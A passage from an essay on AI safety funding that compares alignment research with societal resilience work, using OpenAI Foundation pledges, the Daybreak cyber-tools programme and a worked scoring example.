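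Even if resilience is easier, alignment could still deserve more money because the problem may be much larger. Suppose alignment has a size of 50, a 0.5 chance of being ready in time, and a 0.8 share of work that later AI would not have done. If $100 million solves 0.2% of the problem, the score is 0.04, well below option A's 0.112. If it solves 0.6%, the score is 0.12, slightly above option A's. Nobody can yet measure progress on alignment well enough to tell 0.2% from 0.6%.

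### Funding and competition with alignment

OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation have both promised large sums. In March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion for several causes, after an earlier commitment of $25 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the foundation's resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. OpenAI made a separate commitment in September, which it describes in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

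| Commitment | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's long-term plan | $25 billion | Resilience and life sciences together, "in the years ahead" |
| Foundation's spending over a year | More than $1 billion | Several programmes, including health and jobs |
| Foundation's first resilience grants | More than $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people |
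| OpenAI's Daybreak programme | $1 billion | Subsidised access to its cyber tools, training, support and partnerships |

These amounts partly overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. The $130 million is the most informative figure because it covers specific grants for resilience. It is about 0.5% of the long-term plan, and less than 0.02% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest this year. Governments contribute too, as Britain did with the £500 million in its November Budget, but much of their spending is in general budgets for health, computing and defence, so the total is hard to calculate.

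Daybreak's $1 billion is not the same as a cash grant of that size. If OpenAI counted its tools at full price but could supply them for a fifth of that, a billion dollars' worth would cost the company $200 million. The recipients also need people to use the tools, and a small water company that receives a list of 500 flaws has to find somebody to fix them. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that critical infrastructure organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences.

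*OpenAI launches Daybreak for frontline defenders* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI intends the money to last six months, which would take it to about March 2027. That is fast enough to help with the present backlog of flaws, but a water company that comes to depend on the tools will need another way to pay for them once the money runs out.

This funding may not take money away from alignment. The OpenAI Foundation named biosecurity and model safety as aims when it first described the resilience programme, and the current plan still includes alignment research. A larger budget could pay for more of both, but the foundation would have to choose between them if the budget were fixed. It has not published how it divides the money.

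Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now calls "only one part of the puzzle". The foundation has a conflict of interest because its wealth depends largely on OpenAI's success. Resilience work requires hospitals, schools and governments to adapt to AI, so an AI company may find it more comfortable than demands to delay a model. Favoring resilience for that reason would harm safety even if no researcher changed jobs.

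Zaremba left frontier AI research in March to run the programme, according to the newsletter Sources. One person's move is only slight evidence about where people are going. It also isn't clear that alignment research lost a specialist, since his earlier work included robotics and what became reasoning models.

Most people who could improve resilience would not otherwise work on alignment. A ventilation engineer or a vaccine-trial nurse is unlikely to become a machine learning researcher. Resilience and alignment projects are more likely to compete for security engineers, policy specialists and donors who are already worried about AI.

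Todd estimates that more than 100,000 people are working to speed AI up, while only thousands work full-time on his priorities, which include alignment and resilience. If 4,000 people worked on those priorities, recruiting 1% of the larger group would increase their number by a quarter.

Donors with a fixed budget for AI safety have to choose between funding alignment research and funding societal resilience. Health ministries can pay for respirators and water regulators can require backups, but alignment research has fewer obvious government funders. These donors may therefore do more good by giving most of their money to alignment and using a smaller part to start resilience projects that governments could take over, such as a first drill or a trial of air filters in 50 schools.
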